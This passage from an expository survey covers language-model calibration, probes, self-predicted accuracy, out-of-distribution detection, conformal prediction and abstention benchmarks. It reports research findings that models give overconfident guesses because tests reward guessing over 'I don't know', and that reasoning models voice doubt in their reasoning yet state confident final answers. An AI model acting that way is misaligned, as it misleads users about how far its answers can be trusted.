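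Checking whether a model's samples agree doesn't help with a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten samples wrongly recommend a four-way stop in Germany, they agree completely, and the check misses the error.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a network's answer is right. Its input is the network's hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it processes the answer. Researchers train the probe on questions whose answers they know, hoping that the network contains information about its errors that never reaches the output.

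Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Correctness Is a Direction*, which they have since retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. They took the average difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. This gave an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the token probabilities. But the direction for school science questions was nearly perpendicular to the one for common misconceptions, and a probe fitted on the science questions failed on the misconceptions.

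Other comparisons also found no consistent advantage for probes over output-based scores. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe barely beat the best output-based score on one programming model (0.842 against 0.838) and lost to it on another (0.677 against 0.703). *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers, and that crude automatic marking can make a probe look informative when it isn't. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes had better raw scores, but output-based scores mostly had lower calibration error after the researchers recalibrated both.

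*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason why hidden states might reveal refusal more reliably than correctness. The network computes whether to refuse a question, so its hidden state must contain a trace of that decision, but it need not represent whether its answer matches the world. In that study, using hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over using question type alone. Hidden states may be more useful for choosing between attempts at the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in the reasoning, they added little to predictions of correctness across different questions once question difficulty was known, but could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

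In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe trained to predict correctness overlooked failures caused by a lack of ability more often than it overlooked near misses.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of right answers as the target, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of two thirds. The trained model received only the question as input.

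The table shows the largest model's AUROC, with the Brier score in brackets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Test questions | Training on trivia only | Training on trivia, arithmetic, code and missing words |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 (0.151) | 0.873 (0.145) |
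| Arithmetic | 0.928 (0.194) | 0.987 (0.042) |
| Code | 0.687 (0.164) | 0.881 (0.109) |
| Missing words | 0.606 (0.431) | 0.853 (0.108) |
| School mathematics | 0.624 (0.200) | 0.752 (0.121) |

After training on trivia alone, the model could already separate the arithmetic questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its confidence on them was badly calibrated, as the poor Brier score shows. School mathematics was new to the model in both columns. Broader training helped there but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

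A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

A well-calibrated system may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, as the driverless car's log showed. A model with lower calibration error can even be worse at this. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two hypothetical models. One is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. The other is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first has the lower calibration error, but only the second model's confidence shows which answers to trust.

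AUROC ranks these two models correctly, scoring them 0.5 and 1. But it also rises with skill at the task, because strong evidence about the answer also helps a model judge whether its answer is right.

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ corrects for skill when a task has only two possible answers. Suppose a model must decide whether sentences come from speech or from writing. Signal detection theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for speech and one for writing. The measure d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

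d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of spoken sentences that the model labels as spoken, and the false-alarm rate is the share of written sentences that it labels as spoken. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 1 − (−1) = 2.

Now take an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer. If it favours neither answer, its scores depend on d′ as follows:

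| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. In practice, software fits it to the whole pattern of ratings, but the table illustrates the idea. A model with a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66 has a meta-d′ of 1, so its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1. A model with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d′ of 2 and a ratio of 0.67. The more skilled model has the higher AUROC, but its confidence ratings make poorer use of the information it has.

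In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with at least 10,000 sentences each: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Mistral's model had a higher ratio on the speech task than DeepSeek's had on the sentiment task, but a lower AUROC. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 across all the tests, so the confidence of these 2025 models was informative on simple tasks but fell short of the ideal in every case.

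The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is unsuitable for most questions that people ask a chatbot, because they have more than two possible answers. Cacioli points out that a model answering an open question does not choose between two alternatives, so there is no d′ to divide by. If researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of results, and the ratio comes out near 1 however well or badly the model judges its own answers. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper used the ratio this way.

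The replacement is an information measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence removes:

Metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the entropy of the right and wrong results, and I is the information that confidence gives about them. The measure is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it fully determines which results are right. The driverless car's log of ten judgements scores only 0.03. Cacioli's four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the highest scorer and from 63% to 80% for the lowest.

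Cacioli also had to withdraw an earlier finding that the most accurate models had the least informative confidence. Most of that pattern came from the automatic marker, which had failed to recognise 53% of one model's right answers because the model put them inside longer sentences. Any measure of a model's self-knowledge on open-ended questions depends on this kind of marking.

### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

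Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn when researchers train them to predict their accuracy. They used ten small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The questions were multiple choice, covering science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic, and the models answered without any written reasoning. For each question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the probabilities of the options:

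Accuracy = probability of the correct option

Output consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, even if that option is wrong.

In one study, researchers trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before answering it. They held out whole topics for testing, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology might be tested on ophthalmology. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from measuring confidence differently, since the models wrote it as a number before training and a probe estimated it afterward.

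Confidence was always trained to match accuracy, not consistency, but it followed accuracy more closely than consistency only when the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a single digit, which is close to the sums in the training set, and the confidence of the model Qwen3.5-9B on this topic had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the held-out medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model reliably chose the wrong option on many medical questions, and its confidence on these was far too high. It never fell below 25%, the chance level, although accuracy was often near zero.

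In tests across subjects, models trained on arithmetic had confidence that tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on everything else. For models trained on the academic or medical questions, confidence tracked consistency everywhere. Over more than 38,000 test questions, the less similar in meaning a question was to the nearest training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy. Confidence began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. On the academic and medical questions, it never came to track accuracy on the held-out topics.

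The German junction shows why this matters. Compare a model that is firmly wrong with one that is firmly right:

| Model | A | B (correct) | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly wrong | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Firmly right | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

If confidence depends only on consistency, two models that answer equally consistently will be equally confident, even if one is right and the other is wrong. Training on questions about foreign traffic law could teach a model that it does badly on them, but in a new domain it has no such record. Its confidence there will be low when its answers vary, which is useful because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. But it will also be confident in an error that it makes every time.

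Yax and colleagues doubt that better training can entirely remove this problem. A model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and a false belief learned from bad text can be as firm as a true one. They note that people may have a similar limitation, since an experiment on human perception found that confidence followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy. They tested only small models, compressed to save memory, on multiple-choice questions. Larger models that reason at length may make fewer consistent errors, but checking for consistency will not reveal those that remain.

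### Why confidence is often too high

A model that has only learned to predict text can't avoid some errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors of this kind that holds even if the training text has no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

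That accounts for errors but not for overconfidence, because the model could give each of its guesses a low probability. Kalai and colleagues blame the overconfidence on how developers test and tune models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

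Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) reports an OpenAI comparison of two models on a set of factual questions. One model declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other declined only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Ranking by right answers puts the second model ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, so that guessing raises the expected score only above a given level of confidence.

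Their argument explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence, since a model could guess at every question and still report 20% confidence. To explain the high confidence, the argument must add that ordinary training doesn't take stated confidence into account. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for right answers alone is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it does nothing to lower the confidence of errors. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) goes further and predicts that such a reward will make models overconfident.

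Comparisons of models before and after this stage of training partly support this explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in their own models, and suggested that reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. They largely restored calibration by flattening the probabilities, using one fixed setting for three different tests. Since flattening makes every choice less extreme in the same way, the original probabilities must still have contained a good deal of information about which answers were right. Cacioli's results are consistent with this. On one set of questions, the confidence of Meta's Llama 3 was less informative after post-training than before (0.26 against 0.30),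 but on another it was slightly more informative (0.157 against 0.145).

Long reasoning may also do harm. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Sha and colleagues in which longer reasoning improved the answers but made confidence a poorer guide to which ones were right. The tasks all involved manipulating digits, so it is unclear whether the finding extends to other tasks. In other work that Liu and colleagues cite, reasoning models that reviewed their own steps sometimes reinforced an error instead of catching it.

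### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If ordinary rewards ignore the stated confidence, an obvious remedy is to mark it. Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence the model reports. A simple combined reward is

Reward = a − (q − a)²

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on a type of question. If it reports 0.6, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 0.95, the penalty is 0.36, and if it reports 0.3, the penalty is 0.33. The penalty is always smallest when the reported confidence q equals the true success rate, which is why statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, based on both the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning and the figure it gives for its final answer.

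Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies as a limit on using it to calibrate stated confidence. If a model writes "95%" nearly every time, it seldom produces the lower figures that the reward is supposed to encourage. The paper's remedy is to first train the model on examples whose confidence targets cover the whole range.

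A proper scoring rule guarantees the best result only on questions like those in training, and a model can get much of the reward by learning which topics it is bad at. Researchers developing these methods prefer reinforcement learning partly because earlier work found that it generalises better to new kinds of question than training on fixed examples. Yax and colleagues trained their models on fixed targets, so their results don't settle what reinforcement learning would achieve. But they penalised the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, much as the Brier score does, and the resulting confidence scores still measured consistency outside the training topics. The best-supported improvement on record is in Kadavath and colleagues' table, where training on more varied tasks raised AUROC on unfamiliar mathematics from 0.62 to 0.75, although the model remained overconfident.

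### Calibration in the models of 2026

AI companies publish little about the calibration of their leading models. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), the GPT-4 report of 2023 was the last from a major developer to include calibration curves. Outside researchers have tested newer models, and their results vary widely by task.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions with clean evidence and again with the evidence buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated confidence closer to its accuracy, averaging 92% confidence and 89% accuracy with clean evidence, and 88% and 81% with buried evidence. But its confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both conditions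 when answers in the same ten- or twenty-point band of confidence are treated as ties.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on this task, with average confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points, while models tested a month earlier had been overconfident by up to 29 points. The newest models' confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the earlier models' did.

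Newer models are not always better calibrated. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models judged whether text contained hallucinations, and found that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were overconfident by 0.18 and 0.16. Among the study's specialised judging models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for only 15%. A model's calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions it was tested on.

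In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to match three answers to the ages of their authors, a task that few models have practised. Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did well. Three others averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches out of three, where random matching would average 1, yet they reported 73% to 88% confidence. One of these got all three wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected by chance, so it was repeatedly making the same kind of mistake rather than guessing at random.

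## Detecting conditions unlike the training data

In the models that Yax and colleagues trained, confidence on unfamiliar topics followed consistency instead of accuracy. A system that could recognise unfamiliar conditions, a task called out-of-distribution detection, could at least discount its confidence there. Existing detectors catch some unfamiliar inputs but miss others that would be obvious to a person, and one kind of change cannot be detected from the input at all.

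### Three kinds of change

A distribution shift can change only the inputs, as a power cut does, or change the right answer for a given input, as a move to Germany does. It can also add a new category.

| What changes | Example at the junction | Visible in the images alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Fog blurs the cyclist, who is still a cyclist | Yes, given enough images |
| The relation between input and right answer | The city changes the rule for dead signals overnight | No |
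| The set of categories | A delivery robot crosses, and the software has no label for it | Often, if the robot looks different to the software |

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a change of inputs as a difference in P(x), the distribution of images, that leaves P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the image, unchanged. A new category is an answer that had zero probability in training.

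A single foggy image may be a rare case from the old conditions, but a thousand in a week show that the inputs have changed. If only the rule for dead signals changes, the images stay the same, so the car must be given the new rule or feedback on its mistakes. One event can also belong to two rows of the table. A power cut changes only the inputs for a car that already has a category for dead signals, but it adds a category for the car whose hypotheses were red, amber and green.

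### Confidence as shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under changed inputs. The researchers distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The right answers stayed the same, so a good system would have lowered its confidence to match its accuracy, but none did so reliably. Calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary images did not usually carry over to distorted ones.

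One method, temperature scaling, flattens all of a network's probabilities by a fixed amount chosen on ordinary data. It worked well on ordinary images but fell behind as the distortion grew. On advertising data with scrambled categories, it did worse than leaving the probabilities alone. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks held up best on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help.

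Ovadia and colleagues also showed images that contained no digits to classifiers trained only on handwritten digits. Most methods still gave confident answers. These networks were small by today's standards, but later work has found similar failures in much larger ones.

### Probability and energy

The simplest detector flags an image if the classifier's highest probability is low. Before calculating probabilities, the classifier gives each category a raw score, called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. As with the car's list of hypotheses, this division discards the overall level of support. The energy score keeps it:

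Energy = −log(sum of e^logit over all categories)

A higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Suppose two images produce these logits:

| Image | Red | Amber | Green | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit red signal | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0.987 | −8.01 |
| Dead signal | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0.987 | −2.01 |

The highest probability is the same for both, but the energy score separates them. It fails if a feature that the dead signal shares with red signals produces a large logit.

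Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty is the right thing to measure when detecting unfamiliar conditions. *Uncertainty Quantification's Role in Metacognition* (Shakarian and Wei, 2025) treats it as the way an agent can recognize that it is in a scenario it has not seen before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, not about whether any of them does.

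A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image, such as an ordinary photograph containing both a desk and a lamp, because two labels fit. On photographs like this, uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 vision models, setting each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too, whether the detector used probability, energy or similar scores.

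### Distance from the training features

Another detector ignores the final answer and examines the features, the numbers that the network computes just before it. An engineer records the average features of each category in the training data and how much they vary. The detector then measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest category average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

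Squared distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the new image's list of features, μ is the category average and Σ describes how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation from the average by that feature's variance and adds the results. A deviation of 3 contributes 9 if the variance is 1, but only 0.09 if the variance is 100, so a deviation counts most when deviations of that size were rare in training.

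Feature distance cannot detect a difference that the network never learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to flag dogs as unlike the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require knowing how a cat differs from a dog, so the network gave both animals similar features.

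Even when a network represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, hundreds of irrelevant features can obscure it. Li and colleagues raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in the features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

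### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Where the training data settle the answer, the networks should agree, and where the data leave it open, they may differ. The entropy of their averaged prediction splits into two parts:

Total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them

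Suppose two networks in an ensemble each give red and green a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty of their averaged prediction is 1 bit, all of it from uncertainty within each network. If instead one network is certain of red and the other of green, the average and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. An engineer can attribute the uncertainty to chance in the first case and to the networks' lack of knowledge in the second.

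The networks in an ensemble can fail on the same inputs, as can monitors that learned from the same data. Li and colleagues argue that more training data makes this worse, because fewer networks fit the data, and those that do also agree about unfamiliar objects. When they tested a related Bayesian method, detection got worse as the familiar training data grew. The good results for ensembles in 2019 are consistent with this criticism, because they came mostly from distorted images of known categories, whereas the criticism is mainly about new categories.

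One variation uses networks with different designs. Shakarian describes a system that learns which network's disagreement with the main network tends to signal an error in the main network, although all of the networks were trained on the same data.

### Larger models and extra training

Larger models learn more features, which helps them detect unfamiliar inputs. But DINOv2, the largest vision model that Li and colleagues tested, did not fully separate ordinary photographs from a difficult set of new categories, even though it had learned from internet-scale image data. The researchers trained a simple classifier on its features with examples of both groups, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect, and practical detectors did worse.

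Adding an "anything else" category works if the examples in it resemble what the system later encounters. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to give low-confidence answers on a broad collection of foreign images improved detection on most tests of new categories, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on distorted images of familiar objects. That may be the wrong choice for a car in fog, because recognising a blurred cyclist is more useful than reporting that the image is blurred.

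Vision-language models have no fixed list of categories, and developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot be sure what is new to a model. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for ordinary objects in settings or forms that the training data probably covered poorly, such as an object with little connection to the main subject of a photograph. They found candidates using models that score how well an image matches a label, and people checked the results. Ten vision-language models did markedly worse on the resulting 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on ordinary ones, even though the object categories were common.

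The drop shows that conditions can be unfamiliar even when the label is familiar. It is weaker evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, because the selected images tended to be difficult for related models. The test also measured only accuracy, not whether the models detected that an image was unusual.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether better algorithms could remove these failures. In their setting, an algorithm is trained only on familiar examples, then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable with the rules available to it as the training data grow. The algorithm must do so at one guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

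If every combination is possible, no algorithm can do this, except with a trivial set of rules. The obstacle is overlap. Suppose 10% of ordinary images show a dark blur, and every unfamiliar image looks exactly the same. If a share α of the images in use is unfamiliar, the two sensible rules have these error rates:

Accept the blur as familiar: α

Flag the blur as unfamiliar: 0.1 × (1 − α)

Accepting is better when α is below 1/11 (about 9%), and flagging is better when α is above that. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so they give no information about α.

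Fang and colleagues proved that, even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable if for every input some available rule flags it, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept as familiar, and the set of rules has finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures the flexibility of a set of rules as the largest number of points they can sort into two groups in every possible way. It is generally finite for a neural network of fixed size, and in ordinary classification a finite value normally guarantees successful learning. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so judging detectors without a fixed threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

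Detection is possible under narrower conditions. With fully connected networks and no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition in principle, but the network would need enough capacity to represent nearly every way of sorting the camera's possible images. If instead there are finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection requires one rule that is nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can work when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, but that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

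Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more hopeful result for cases where every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training examples accumulate. However, nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need unless there is a limit on how widely the familiar data spread. The result also depends on the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which may be missing even when people can easily tell them apart. Dogs and cats, for example, were close together in the features of the network that had learned only aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

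### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, rather than deciding whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, the car's engineers might want the set to miss the true state of a traffic signal at most 10% of the time.

1. They set aside 99 labelled images that the classifier did not see in training.
2. They give each image an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true state.
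3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, the software keeps every state whose score would be 0.7 or less, meaning every state with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the classifier gives red 0.55, amber 0.35 and green 0.10, the set contains red and amber. A set with more than one answer indicates doubt, and some robots use this as a cue to ask for help.

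The cut-off is the 90th score because the new image's score brings the total to 100. If that score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. It is then no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true state. Ties can only raise this chance. With n scores and a target error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the sets are larger.

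The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 images is equally probable. Even then, the 90% is an average. If three quarters of the images come from daytime and the rest from dusk, the sets could succeed on 98% of the daytime images but only 66% of the dusk images and still average 90%. The rate also depends on which 99 images the engineers collected, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

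A change in conditions breaks the assumption. If fog pushes 40% of new scores above 0.7, the sets miss the true state 40% of the time, while the software still reports a 10% error rate. A power cut is worse, because no set drawn from red, amber and green can include "off". Nor can the set be empty, which would at least serve as a warning, because one of the three probabilities is always at least a third.

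### Adjusting from feedback

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, changes the error setting after each case:

Next α = current α + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast α changes. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged, and a success raises α by 0.001. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, so α settles only when about one set in ten leaves out the right answer.

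This works without exchangeability. When α reaches 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so α rises again. When α reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α falls. Since α stays roughly between 0 and 1, the misses can't remain far from one in ten forever. Starting from 0.1, the long-run guarantee is:

Gap between actual miss rate and 10% ≤ 0.91 / (0.01 × number of cases)

The miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.91 points after 10,000. These bounds provide almost no information about the miss rate during the first minutes of a fog bank.

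The method reacts to errors, so it responds only after the change has caused some. Suppose fog raises the miss rate to 40%, and bringing it back to 10% requires lowering α from 0.1 to 0.02. With γ at 0.01, each case initially lowers α by an average of 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.003. The correction therefore takes at least 27 cases, and more in practice because the average step shrinks as misses become rarer. Setting γ to 0.1 would speed this up tenfold, but a single miss in clear weather would then lower α from 0.1 to 0.01.

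The car also has to find out whether each set was right. It can easily check a forecast of where the van will be in two seconds, but nobody tells it the true state of each signal it passes. The guarantee also assumes that the largest possible set always contains the right answer. During a power cut, a car whose sets can include only three signal states, none of them "unlit", would keep widening its sets without ever including the true state.

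### Questions a language model should not answer outright

Researchers have difficulty determining what lies outside a language model's training data, so they mostly test whether the model abstains when a direct answer would be unjustified. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about invented concepts, which resemble the new categories in image recognition. Its results suggest that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones.

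Other questions lack information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have several readings, from underspecified ones, which are clear but omit a fact needed for the answer. For example, an owner might ask how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. Unlike an ambiguous request, whose wording contains the competing readings, an underspecified one has nothing in it that marks the gap, so a model can silently assume a typical weight.

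Underspecified questions are common even in standard tests. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), whose title is an example, used a language model to classify test questions and found that between about 16% and just over half were underspecified, depending on the dataset.

The broadest test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that called for abstention, including ones with no known answer, false premises or missing context. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem counted as abstaining. An automatic judge, which agreed with human markers 88% of the time, scored the replies. Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from almost none to nearly all of these questions, and model size made little difference.

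Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training them to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave final answers that didn't reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even though they failed to abstain. The failure in these cases was in control, since monitoring had worked at least partly.

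Instructions and training can help models abstain. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, with little loss of precision, when a prompt listed situations that call for abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to abstain and to explain what was wrong with a question. On unanswerable questions, the model matched or beat much larger models that lacked this training.

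Those 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still have trouble. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with another wrong one. Abstention should have risen sharply, but it rose by 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, OpenAI's Astra (11.1 points) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

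The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the right answer was present, from never for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% of the time for Astra. Some of that abstention was reasonable, since a model may not know the answer. But as a detector of missing answers, Astra's abstention would have an AUROC of only 0.56. A model that abstains often may be cautious in general rather than able to recognise which questions call for abstaining.

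Events can also make a language model's answer out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this drift as a difference between the right answer at the end of a model's training and the right answer now. It separates two errors in questions about who holds an office. A model may name someone who had already left by the end of its training, or the person who held the office at that time and has since left. The second answer was correct when training ended, so neither the wording of the question nor a check against the training data will reveal the error.

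Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on a set of questions about current affairs tended to abstain less when events had made a question outdated. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked the time-sensitive questions in five widely used datasets and found that between 24% and 64% of the official answers were out of date, so a model with current information could have a correct answer marked wrong.

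## Following a situation as it changes

A description of the traffic at the dark junction is out of date within a second, whereas the name of an office-holder may stay correct for years. The van pulls out, the cyclist disappears behind it and the pedestrian leaves the kerb. The car's sensors detect only part of this at any moment, and their readings are sometimes wrong. To stay current, the car has to start from its last estimate of the scene, predict how things have probably changed, and correct the prediction with the next sensor readings.

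### The belief update

Engineers call this problem planning under partial observation, and usually model it as a partially observable Markov decision process. The system stores a belief, which here means a probability for every state the world might be in. After each action and observation, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum runs over all the old states s. The symbols mean the following:

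- b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′.
- a is the action the system has just taken, such as holding its speed.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the assumed rule of change, the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the system does a.
- o is the new observation, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing it if the world is now in s′.
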